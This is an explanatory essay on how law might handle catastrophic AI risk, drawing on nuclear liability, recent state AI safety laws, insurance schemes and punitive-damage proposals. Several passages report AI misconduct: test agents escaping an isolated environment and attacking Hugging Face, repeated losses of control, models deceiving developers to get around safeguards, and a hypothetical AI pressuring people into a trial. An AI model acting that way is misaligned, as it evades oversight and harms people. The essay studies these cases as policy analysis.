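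The heads of several AI companies have publicly warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, so they could hardly deny knowing about the risk. But a prosecutor would also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular project created a substantial risk and that the project's benefits did not justify that risk. That would be very hard while experts disagree so much about how likely a catastrophe is.

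### Injunctions against threatened harm

A civil court can order someone to stop a dangerous activity before it causes harm. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), a company had opened a hazardous waste dump, with state permits, partly inside an Illinois village. The site lay above an abandoned coal mine, and the village's experts predicted that the ground would sink, crack the clay around the trenches and let chemicals into the groundwater. They also thought some of the chemicals might react and cause a fire or explosion.

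After a 104-day trial, the judge ordered the company to close the site and remove all the waste. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the order, although nobody had been hurt. It said that a court need not wait for harm that is "highly probable", but might refuse to act if the harm is uncertain. Geologists later found that chemicals had moved through the soil much faster than the original studies had predicted.

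The judges' test could not be used to prevent most of the accidents that nuclear regulators worry about. A meltdown with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year is not "highly probable", however much damage it would do. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result in *Wilsonville* but criticised the test for this reason. He thought a court should require a lower probability when the harm would be more severe, much as the judges in *Ethyl* had reasoned about regulators. His approach would allow an injunction against a rare catastrophe, but a judge would have to estimate its probability.

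### Damages for being put at risk

People exposed to a danger sometimes sue for the cost of regular medical tests, known as medical monitoring. Michael Buckley, a pipefitter for the Metro-North railway, breathed asbestos dust for about an hour a day during three years of work at Grand Central Terminal in New York. He was not ill, but his experts estimated that the dust had added 1 to 5 percentage points to his risk of dying of cancer, and that he needed extra tests costing $950 a year for 36 years, or about $34,000 in total.

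In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), a suit under a federal law on railway injuries, the US Supreme Court refused to award Buckley a lump sum for medical tests or damages for his fear of cancer. Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out that tens of millions of Americans may have been exposed to substances that could justify some kind of medical monitoring. Paying all of them could leave less money for those who fell ill, and insurance might already cover some of the tests. He did not rule out a more limited remedy, such as a fund that pays for tests as people have them. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg would have let Buckley recover the cost of the tests.

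State courts disagree about whether people exposed to a hazard can recover money before they fall ill. In 1987 New Jersey's highest court upheld an award of about $8 million for medical tests for residents whose well water a rubbish dump had contaminated, but it refused damages for their increased risk of disease. In 2020 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a claim by Chicago residents who feared lead from their water pipes, because it did not regard an increased risk as an injury.

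Damages of this kind are a poor fit for the risk of an AI catastrophe. No medical test would detect or reduce such a risk. A claimant would also have to show how much one company had added to a danger that everybody shares.

### Whether a risk is itself a harm

Suppose a reactor runs for a year with a badly corroded lid before its owner repairs it, and no accident occurs. Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that the neighbours were still harmed, because their prospects were worse during that year. She reasoned that people care about their chances as well as about what finally happens to them, and that a sensible person would pay something to avoid living next to that reactor.

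The obvious objection is that most risks leave people no worse off. If the neighbours never knew about the lid and it never broke, their lives went as they would have without the risk. Stephen Perry has developed a version of this objection, based on the point that a probability often reflects how little people know about a situation. If the metal was strong enough to last the year, the neighbours were never going to be hurt, and the engineers' estimate described the limits of their knowledge.

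John Oberdiek replies in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that risk takes away safe options. A trap hidden on a path makes the path unsafe even for someone who takes another route, and that person has lost a safe option whether or not they find out. The argument works well for the trap, but it is less clear what option the neighbours lost if staying at home turned out to be safe. To answer that, Oberdiek has to judge an option's safety by what people could reasonably have known at the time.

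It may be better to say that the owner wronged the neighbours without harming them. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein gives the example of a stranger who breaks into someone's house, takes a nap and leaves without a trace. The homeowner is no worse off but still has a complaint. Similarly, the reactor's owner had no right to risk the neighbours' lives to save the cost of a shutdown. But almost everything people do puts others at some risk, so this argument needs a test of which risks are unjustified.

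A legislature can punish unjustified risks without deciding whether they are harms. That question matters more for damages, which are meant to make up for a loss. This may be why the British courts could convict the Science Museum even though nobody had fallen ill, while Buckley could not recover damages despite a measurable risk of cancer.

### California's SB 1047

California legislators argued over the same question when they tried to regulate the companies that train the most capable AI models. Under the April 2024 text in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the attorney general could seek a civil penalty for violating the bill's safety duties. The bill summary did not list harm as a condition for the penalty.

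Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, objected in July 2024 that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so officials might punish companies for not following the wrong ones. Instead, it wanted the state to hold companies responsible for the catastrophes they caused. In August the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted much of this. Under the amended bill, the main penalties would apply only if a violation caused death, injury, damage or theft, or created an "imminent risk or threat to public safety". The attorney general could still ask a judge for an injunction.

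The word "imminent" would have limited the penalties the state could seek. A company that trained a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster over the next few years might have created an unreasonable risk, but hardly an imminent one. The state could then have sought an injunction but not the main penalties.

The amended bill would still have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered models based on their size and cost, even if they were used for harmless purposes, and left out smaller models that might be dangerous. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting.

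### The laws that passed

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed, and the three laws now have similar rules. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

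| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit every year | No | No | Yes |
| File a statement before developing a model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum main penalty, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
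| Maximum main penalty, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

None of these penalties requires harm. California's attorney general can sue a large developer under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* if it fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". A framework is the developer's published plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

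Most of these duties concern information. A developer must publish its framework, report on each new model and send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it has a defence if it made them reasonably and in good faith. The state can prove a breach of these duties without estimating the risk. Davis-Besse's owner paid $28 million for breaching this kind of duty.

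The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a company to file a statement before developing a model, but this duty is mostly administrative. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. A company that develops a model without filing one can be fined $1,000 a day. The state cannot refuse permission because a model is dangerous, as the NRC can with a reactor, or halt a model, as some federal proposals would allow.

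The developer's duty to follow its own framework relates most directly to the danger. If a developer promises in its framework to have outsiders test every new model before its own staff use it, and then skips the test, the state can seek a penalty even if the model turns out to be harmless. But if the developer never promised a test, skipping it is not a breach, however dangerous the model may be. The developer also chooses the level of risk at which its safeguards apply, and it can weaken the framework later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A reactor's owner, by contrast, needs the NRC's approval to change the leak limit in its licence.

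Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, including the developer's own framework, but they do not have to decide whether that framework is good enough. The audits are still useful because the attorney general might not otherwise find out about a skipped test.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further by prohibiting developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no such prohibition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends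 the RAISE Act* notes that the maximum penalties also fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

California's legislators made similar cuts to SB 53 before passing it. They reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under the Illinois and New York laws, a developer that loses control of a model must report it as a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. A near miss may still be reportable if the model deceived its developer to get around safeguards in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke such deception. Many other near misses would go unreported, although nuclear regulators learned a great deal from near misses in their industry.

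A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that the main duties cover. If a developer could save $20 million by skipping a safeguard, the first penalty would do little to deter it, except through bad publicity. The maximum fine for Davis-Besse's owner grew every day it broke the rule.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated computer environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. California served OpenAI with a subpoena in September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November.

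The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about both. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

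The older laws offer stronger remedies than SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

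Unlike the villagers of Wilsonville, Bonta can point to an attack that has already happened. He could seek penalties for what OpenAI did in July without proving that a worse attack would have followed. To get an order controlling future tests, he would probably need to show that the danger continues, and the other incidents OpenAI has admitted would be important evidence. Proving all of them would show that OpenAI repeatedly lost control of its agents, but he would need further evidence that the next loss of control could be a catastrophe.

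## Paying for a catastrophe after it happens

The threat of damages gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, but it works badly for catastrophes, mainly because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

### Why the threat of damages fails

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an AI developer with $5 billion in assets. Its model has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, and the developer can buy one of three safety programmes to reduce that chance. The last two columns below add the price of each programme to the expected loss, assuming the developer must pay for damage until its money runs out.

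| Safety programme | Price | Remaining risk | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but the developer is better off with the basic one because a $200 billion disaster would cost it only $5 billion. In a 1986 article, "The Judgment Proof Problem", Shavell argued that companies that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care and do too much of the dangerous activity. They also have little reason to buy insurance, since much of the premium would cover losses they would not otherwise have to pay.

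Even a rich company may avoid paying if victims cannot prove what caused the harm. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses AI to steal someone's bank details. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone who developed it. In a negligence case, the victim must also link the harm to the developer's carelessness, for example by showing that another month of testing would have revealed the fault.

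About 2,000 people sued over illnesses they blamed on the Three Mile Island accident, and their main obstacle was proving the cause. In 1996 a federal judge dismissed their claims, largely because they could not show that they had received enough radiation to have caused their illnesses. An appeal court upheld the decision in ten test cases, and the other claims eventually failed too.

The worst disasters might leave nobody to sue, or no working courts. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, calls these harms "practically non-compensable" in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. He also uses the term for disasters after which the courts still work but the damages are more than any company or insurer could pay. If an AI system killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, damages would total $10 trillion.

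### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, American electricity companies feared that one nuclear accident could ruin them. Insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, less than 1% of the $7 billion worst case in WASH-740, a 1957 government study. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped victims' total compensation at $560 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with money from the industry.

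The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that owners now buy $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, wherever the accident happened. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the limit on these "retrospective premiums" at about $158 million per reactor. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance*, the pool has 95 reactors, including one in California that no longer runs. It could therefore raise

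95 × $158 million ≈ $15 billion.

A court can add a surcharge of up to 5% if the money looks likely to run out. The surcharge and the first $500 million bring the total to about $16.3 billion, which is the cap on what victims can recover.

After a $10 billion accident, for example, the site's insurers would pay the first $500 million and the owners would owe $100 million for each reactor in the pool. A company with ten reactors would owe $1 billion, even if they were all on the other side of the country. The money would arrive slowly, because owners would have to pay at most about $25 million a year for each reactor.

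After a $100 billion accident, victims would get about 16 cents for each dollar of loss unless Congress gave them more. The Price-Anderson Act commits Congress to consider doing so but guarantees no amount. The Tokyo court that ruled for TEPCO's shareholders in 2022 put the cost of the Fukushima accident at about $97 billion, nearly six times the American liability cap. That figure included dismantling the reactors, which the Act does not cover.

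The Act gives victims some help in return for the cap. Since 1966, owners have had to give up certain defences after what the law calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Victims then do not have to prove that anyone was careless, and owners cannot use a victim's own carelessness as a defence. Victims can sue up to three years after discovering an injury, even if state law sets an earlier deadline. They must still prove that the accident caused the injury.

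The NRC decides whether an accident qualifies, and in 1980 it ruled that Three Mile Island did not, because too little radiation had escaped and the damage outside the plant was too small. The insurers had nevertheless opened a local office within days of the accident and paid evacuees' living expenses. They eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs.

The Act does little to punish the owner responsible for an accident, who pays no more per reactor into the shared pool than any other owner. An owner's main financial reasons to be careful are that it would probably lose its own plant in an accident and that the NRC can shut the plant down. But the pool gives every owner a financial reason to care how well the others run their plants.

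In March 2024 Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act to the end of 2065. The expiry date mainly matters for new reactors, because plants licensed before then keep their cover.

### Exclusive liability in other countries

In the United States, victims can in principle sue anyone liable under state law, such as the maker of a faulty pump. The plant's insurance and the shared pool then pay on that company's behalf. Most other countries with nuclear plants let victims sue only the operator. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 both set this rule, along with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

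Under exclusive liability, victims know whom to sue, and suppliers don't each have to buy separate cover for the same accident. But a supplier of defective equipment may owe the victims nothing. In 2016 a Tokyo court rejected claims by about 3,800 people against General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had built the reactors at Fukushima, because Japanese law makes only the operator liable.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists three layers of cover under the Paris system: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member countries jointly. The total of €1.5 billion is roughly a tenth of the American amount.

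Japan does not cap an operator's liability, but when the tsunami struck, its law required only 120 billion yen of cover per site, about 1% of the 13.3 trillion yen in the shareholders' case. TEPCO could not have paid the rest by itself, so the government set up a body to lend it the money. Although TEPCO was liable for the full amount, victims still depended on the state to make sure they were paid.

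### *Duke Power* and the argument over subsidy

In the 1970s, Duke Power was building two nuclear plants in North and South Carolina. An environmental group, a trade union and 40 people who lived nearby argued that the $560 million cap was unconstitutional. A federal judge agreed in 1977. He thought the cap encouraged carelessness and unfairly made accident victims bear the cost of a technology that benefited everybody.

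The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent in 1978 in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress could reasonably use a liability cap to encourage private companies to build reactors. An accident costing more than $560 million seemed very unlikely, and Congress had said it would respond if one happened. He doubted that the cap would make owners careless, because they needed a licence and could lose their own plant. Victims also got a guaranteed fund and easier claims, which might be worth more than the right to sue a bankrupt company.

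The justices had to decide whether the neighbours could sue before any accident had happened. They held that the plants' normal operation would harm the neighbours by warming nearby lakes and releasing small amounts of radiation. They also accepted that the plants would probably not exist without the Act.

People who call the cap a subsidy can cite that last finding. The industry replies that taxpayers have never paid a claim under the Act and that owners finance the pool themselves. But a free guarantee has value even if nobody uses it, just as fire insurance does in a year without a fire.

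The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of a very large accident. Suppose that an accident costing $200 billion has a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year at each reactor. About $184 billion of the loss lies above the cap, so the guarantee is worth

1/100,000 × $184 billion = $1.84 million a year

for each reactor. At 1 in a million, it is worth only $184,000.

Published estimates vary even more. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor a year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the estimate in 1998 and got $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

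Some of this benefit would exist without the Act, because a company with one reactor and $2 billion in assets would leave most of a $200 billion loss unpaid even if Congress had not capped its liability.

### Trout's insured cap for AI

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, though it accepts that the sources and likelihood of a catastrophe are less clear for AI. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, bases a detailed proposal on the same parallel. Developers of the most capable models would have strict and exclusive liability, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that caused catastrophic losses or "easily could have". Developers would have to insure against this liability.

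A cap seems an odd way to deter catastrophes, but Trout points out that a company's assets already limit what it can pay. A cap set well above those assets, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, would increase the amount at stake. Suppose that Ramakrishnan's $5 billion developer had to insure itself for $50 billion. If the premium equalled the insurer's expected loss, the developer would pay

basic programme: $10 million + 1% × $50 billion = $510 million

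advanced programme: $50 million + 0.5% × $50 billion = $300 million

comprehensive programme: $200 million + 0.1% × $50 billion = $250 million.

The developer would now choose the comprehensive programme, although the cap is only a quarter of the possible damage. This depends on the insurer being able to tell the programmes apart and charge accordingly. If the insurer charged everyone the same, the developer would have no financial reason to buy any of them.

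Trout also expects insurance to correct developers' over-optimism. The developers that move fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger, and an insurer would charge them for the risk now, however small they think it is.

Including near misses in liability would have a limited effect, because a near miss that caused $5 million of damage would lead to a $5 million claim, which is trivial for a large developer. The main benefit would be information for insurers and regulators.

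Someone would also have to decide which events "easily could have" been catastrophes. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable AI incident. The nuclear industry's own threshold has had only one serious test, the worst reactor accident in the US, which fell below it.

The size of the sums is another difficulty. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks they would just do less. Even $200 billion is about thirteen times what the nuclear pool can raise from 95 reactors. If five AI developers shared a layer of that size equally, each would owe $40 billion for an accident at one of the others. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies currently tend to stop at around $10 billion, so a $200 billion scheme would probably need government backing.

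### When insurers make industries safer

The nuclear industry provides fairly good evidence that insurers can do more than pay claims. Trout says that American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells liability cover, employs specialist engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with owners. A second insurer, which the owners run, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The industry founded INPO in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, to inspect plants and spread good practice.

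INPO usually keeps its findings private, but in the late 1980s it sent its warnings about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to the owner's board and the NRC after the owner had ignored them. The company's two top executives then lost their jobs. But INPO's inspections failed to stop the corrosion at Davis-Besse. It is also hard to say how much of INPO's influence comes from the insurers and how much from the owners' fear of the NRC.

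Studies of other industries suggest that the effect of insurance on safety depends on how insurers set their prices. In the 1990s Michigan stopped using a state fund to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks, and owners turned to private insurers, who charged less for safer tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in 2011 that the change had reduced leaks by more than 20%. By contrast, a 2004 study by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia suggests that compulsory car insurance increased road deaths, presumably because some drivers took less care once they had insurance.

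Insurers can estimate the risk that a fuel tank will leak from its age, its wall thickness and records of thousands of past leaks, but they have no such records for AI catastrophes. Trout thinks this lack of data will lead them to study the causes of accidents, inspect developers closely and press for stricter regulation, as nuclear insurers have done. He also expects insurers to pool their money, so that none would lose customers to a less demanding rival.

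Van der Merwe and colleagues are more doubtful. They note that some scholars think people overstate insurers' ability to monitor customers, and that insurers may refuse to cover a danger that is enormous and very uncertain. Nuclear insurers have had almost 70 years to study reactors and still provide only $500 million of the $16.3 billion. A developer might therefore be unable to buy the cover the law requires, and compulsory insurance would then work as a ban.

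### Weil's punitive damages

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when something smaller goes wrong. In one example, an AI system runs a clinical trial and tricks or pressures people into taking part. The drug injures 100 of them, at a cost of $100,000 each. A jury also finds that using the system created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. The developer would pay that $2 billion as punitive damages, so each victim would receive $20 million on top of $100,000 in compensation.

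Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for one victim's share:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to pay for. CP is the victim's own compensation, and CT is the total expected harm from the developer's conduct that is ordinary and can be paid for.

The last fraction adjusts for the kind of accident. EP measures how far precautions against this kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. EP is 1 if halving the injuries would halve that risk, and 0.2 if it would cut the risk by only 10%. EA is the average of this measure over all payable harms. An injury caused by a system that deceived its supervisors would therefore lead to a larger award than one caused by a system that misread a date.

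Take a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. At $10 million a life, the loss would be $80 quadrillion, so

N = 1/1,000,000 × $80 quadrillion = $80 billion.

Suppose that the system also has a 10% chance of causing an ordinary accident that costs its victims $10 million in total. CT is then 10% of $10 million, or $1 million. If the accident happens and the last fraction equals 1, the victims together receive

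$80 billion × ($10 million / $1 million) = $800 billion.

The award has to be ten times N because the developer has only a 10% chance of having to pay it.

Weil's example leaves this step out. The punitive damages in the clinical trial add up to exactly N, which is right only if the developer was certain to face such a case. If the chance was 10%, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. Weil also writes that finding CT mostly means working out how much harm the system has actually done, which would bring the same error into the formula.

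N is much harder to estimate. Weil suggests that organisations that test AI models could list the ways a system might cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that it would do it if capable. The total would be a minimum, because the list would be incomplete. Jurors would hear rival experts and decide, without hindsight, what the developer should have believed when it released the system.

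He accepts that juries would make mistakes, but told AXRP that this would not matter much as long as they did not lean consistently one way. That is too optimistic when awards are this large, because a developer cannot pay more than it has, so excessive awards may not fully offset those that are too low. For example, a developer with $100 billion in assets might be one that should pay $80 billion. If half of all juries would award nothing and half would award $160 billion, the average award would be correct, but the developer could pay at most $100 billion and so would expect to pay only $50 billion.

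Very few companies could pay $800 billion, so the award, like damages for a catastrophe, would often exceed the developer's assets. A developer with $100 billion could pay the full award for an $80 billion risk only if the chance of a smaller accident were at least 80%. The proposal therefore works best for systems that go wrong often and visibly before they cause a catastrophe. Weil acknowledges that it would deter too little if developers thought smaller accidents unlikely, and that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents might do little to prevent large ones.

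American law would have to change as well. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. State legislatures could change that rule, but not the constitutional limits on the size of awards. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would be lawful, and Weil's clinical trial award is 200 times the compensation. In a 1993 case more helpful to Weil, the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions.

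Weil also wants strict liability, and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous abilities, but he rejects Price-Anderson as a template for AI. He argues that engineers know how to make reactors safe, so it matters less if the public bears the loss above the cap. No one yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, so he wants developers to bear the whole risk.

### Abnormally dangerous activities and two opposite bills

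American courts already impose strict liability for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting or storing explosives near houses. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how great the danger is, whether care can remove it, how valuable the activity is and whether it is common. Weil thinks that training and releasing advanced AI could qualify. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this is conceivable but note that courts rarely add to the list. Courts also usually hold the user of a dangerous object liable, not the company that sold it. Ramakrishnan adds that the case for including AI will weaken as more companies build powerful models and the activity becomes common.

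A legislature could settle the matter. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a model bill that would impose strict liability on developers of the most powerful models for catastrophic harm. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defines such harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The harm can come from one event or build up over a year.

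Victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. If several developers had worked on the model, victims could claim the full amount from any of them. A developer that published its model's weights, the numerical values needed to run or modify it, would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), also called SB 3444, takes nearly the opposite approach. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026. It would protect a developer from liability for "critical harm" unless the developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model and publish a report on its tests. A developer could instead qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements for AI or by letting a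 federal agency test its models.

If terrorists used an AI model to make a biological weapon and killed 200 people, the developer would have to pay under the model bill even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Under SB 3444, even a careless developer would pay nothing as long as it had met the publication rules and had not been reckless.

The two bills differ in which disasters they cover. SB 3444 applies only to harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to acts by an AI without meaningful human involvement that would be crimes if a person committed them. If a human hacker used an AI model to do $2 billion of damage, SB 3444 would usually not protect the developer, who would face an ordinary negligence suit, whereas the model bill would make the developer strictly liable.

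The model bill would be most useful for disasters that are large enough to count as catastrophes but small enough for the developer to pay for. A large developer could pay for $5 billion of damage, and under strict liability victims would not have to prove that its testing was inadequate. A $5 trillion disaster would bankrupt the developer under any liability rule, and the institute's summary of the bill does not mention compulsory insurance. The new rule applies only after a catastrophe, so it would not cover the smaller accidents that Weil relies on.

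SB 3444 resembles Price-Anderson in limiting liability, but it offers victims far less in return. Reactor owners must provide a large fund and give up legal defences, whereas AI developers would have to publish documents and would decide how strict their own safety protocols should be. In *Duke Power* the Supreme Court did not decide whether a legislature must replace the claims it takes away, because Price-Anderson had replaced them. A challenge to a law like SB 3444 might force judges to answer that question.

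Van der Merwe and colleagues object to this kind of protection for more practical reasons. A developer that is safe from lawsuits once it meets a standard has less reason to exceed it, and AI safety methods are still too new to lock in.

### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan would rather keep ordinary negligence law, under which a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. This is mainly because AI models produce large benefits that their developers aren't paid for. If a developer had to pay whenever someone misused advice about safe doses of a medicine, it would probably make its model refuse to answer such questions, even though the answers help many more people than they harm. Under negligence law, it would pay only if giving the answer was unreasonable.

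Weil replies that governments can reward useful AI with grants and tax credits. Ramakrishnan doubts that any subsidy could be precise enough to change how a model answers one kind of question.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about dangers that no precaution can remove. Weil argues that negligence law cannot deal with these dangers because a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model at all may be negligent. Courts have applied the same reasoning to drug companies when a medicine was too dangerous for anyone to use.

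He argues that negligence law can deter a company better than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt it. For example, a developer with less than $1 trillion might have two ways to release a model. Each has a 1% chance of disaster, which would do $1 trillion of damage with the cautious release and $5 trillion with the more profitable one. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence law, it has a reason to choose the cautious release, because a jury might find that choice reasonable and the company would then survive.

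The argument is sound, but his own example of a $5 billion developer shows its limits. If courts required the advanced programme, the developer would pay $50 million for it and face no liability. It would choose that over the basic programme, which would still have an expected cost of $60 million. Under strict liability, it would have chosen the basic programme. If courts required the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million, the developer would return to the basic programme and accept the risk of bankruptcy. It would need more than $30 billion in assets for the comprehensive programme to be its cheapest choice under negligence law, compared with $37.5 billion under strict liability.

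Ramakrishnan does not think negligence law is enough. A developer that investigates the dangers of its model creates evidence that victims can later use against it, so fear of lawsuits may discourage it from looking. Strict liability would not solve this problem, because proof that a company knew of a danger can still lead to punitive damages. He would make some claims easier to prove by letting a jury infer carelessness when a model has clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. But he concludes that AI urgently needs regulation before harm occurs, with government officials or independent experts checking that developers investigate and reduce the risks.

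Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reported on 7 October that a Democrat in the US House of Representatives had released a draft bill to help people harmed by AI sue its developers. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for dealing with catastrophic risks. Making it easier to sue would help victims who now struggle to prove their case, but it would not increase the amount a bankrupt developer could pay.

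## Arguments for and against acting on weak evidence

No developer could pay for the worst disasters that AI might cause, so the threat of damages is unlikely to prevent them. Governments would have to act beforehand, perhaps without good evidence that such a disaster is likely. People who want governments to act this early often appeal to the precautionary principle, a name for several quite different rules.

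### Three precautionary principles

In 2002 Jonathan Wiener and Michael Rogers, comparing American and European regulation, sorted the many published versions of the precautionary principle into three. The mildest says that uncertainty does not justify inaction. Governments adopted a rule of this kind at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. According to the text quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, governments may not postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage just because the science is not fully certain. Under this rule, a government can still do nothing if it has a better reason, such as the cost.

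A stronger version of the precautionary principle treats uncertainty about a serious threat as a reason to act. Campaigners and scientists who met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin in the late 1990s wrote that people should take precautions even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The strictest version, also in their statement, requires anyone who proposes a dangerous activity to prove that it is safe. Applicants for reactor licences already face a similar rule.

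Suppose that tests cannot settle whether a new AI model would help a novice make a dangerous virus. Under the Rio rule, legislators could not reject a cheap outside test merely because nobody had proved the danger. If uncertainty is a reason to act, they should require some precaution, though the principle does not specify which one or how much to spend. If the developer must prove safety, it cannot release the model until there is a way to prove it. None of these rules requires a government to act on pure conjecture. EU law accepts the precautionary principle but does not let authorities restrict a product because of a hypothetical risk.

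Ethics Unwrapped doubts that the precautionary principle helps much with AI, because experts disagree so widely about the facts. This is a fair criticism of the Rio version, which only bars using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. It applies less to the rule that developers must prove safety, because disagreement among experts is then enough to stop a project.

### Four premises

The best argument for acting on AI now does not depend on any official wording. It has four premises:

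1. The loss would be vast and irreversible.
2. Its probability is not negligible, or nobody can put a reliable upper limit on it.
3. Waiting for proof may mean waiting until it is too late.
4. The cost of precaution is limited.

Therefore governments should act now.

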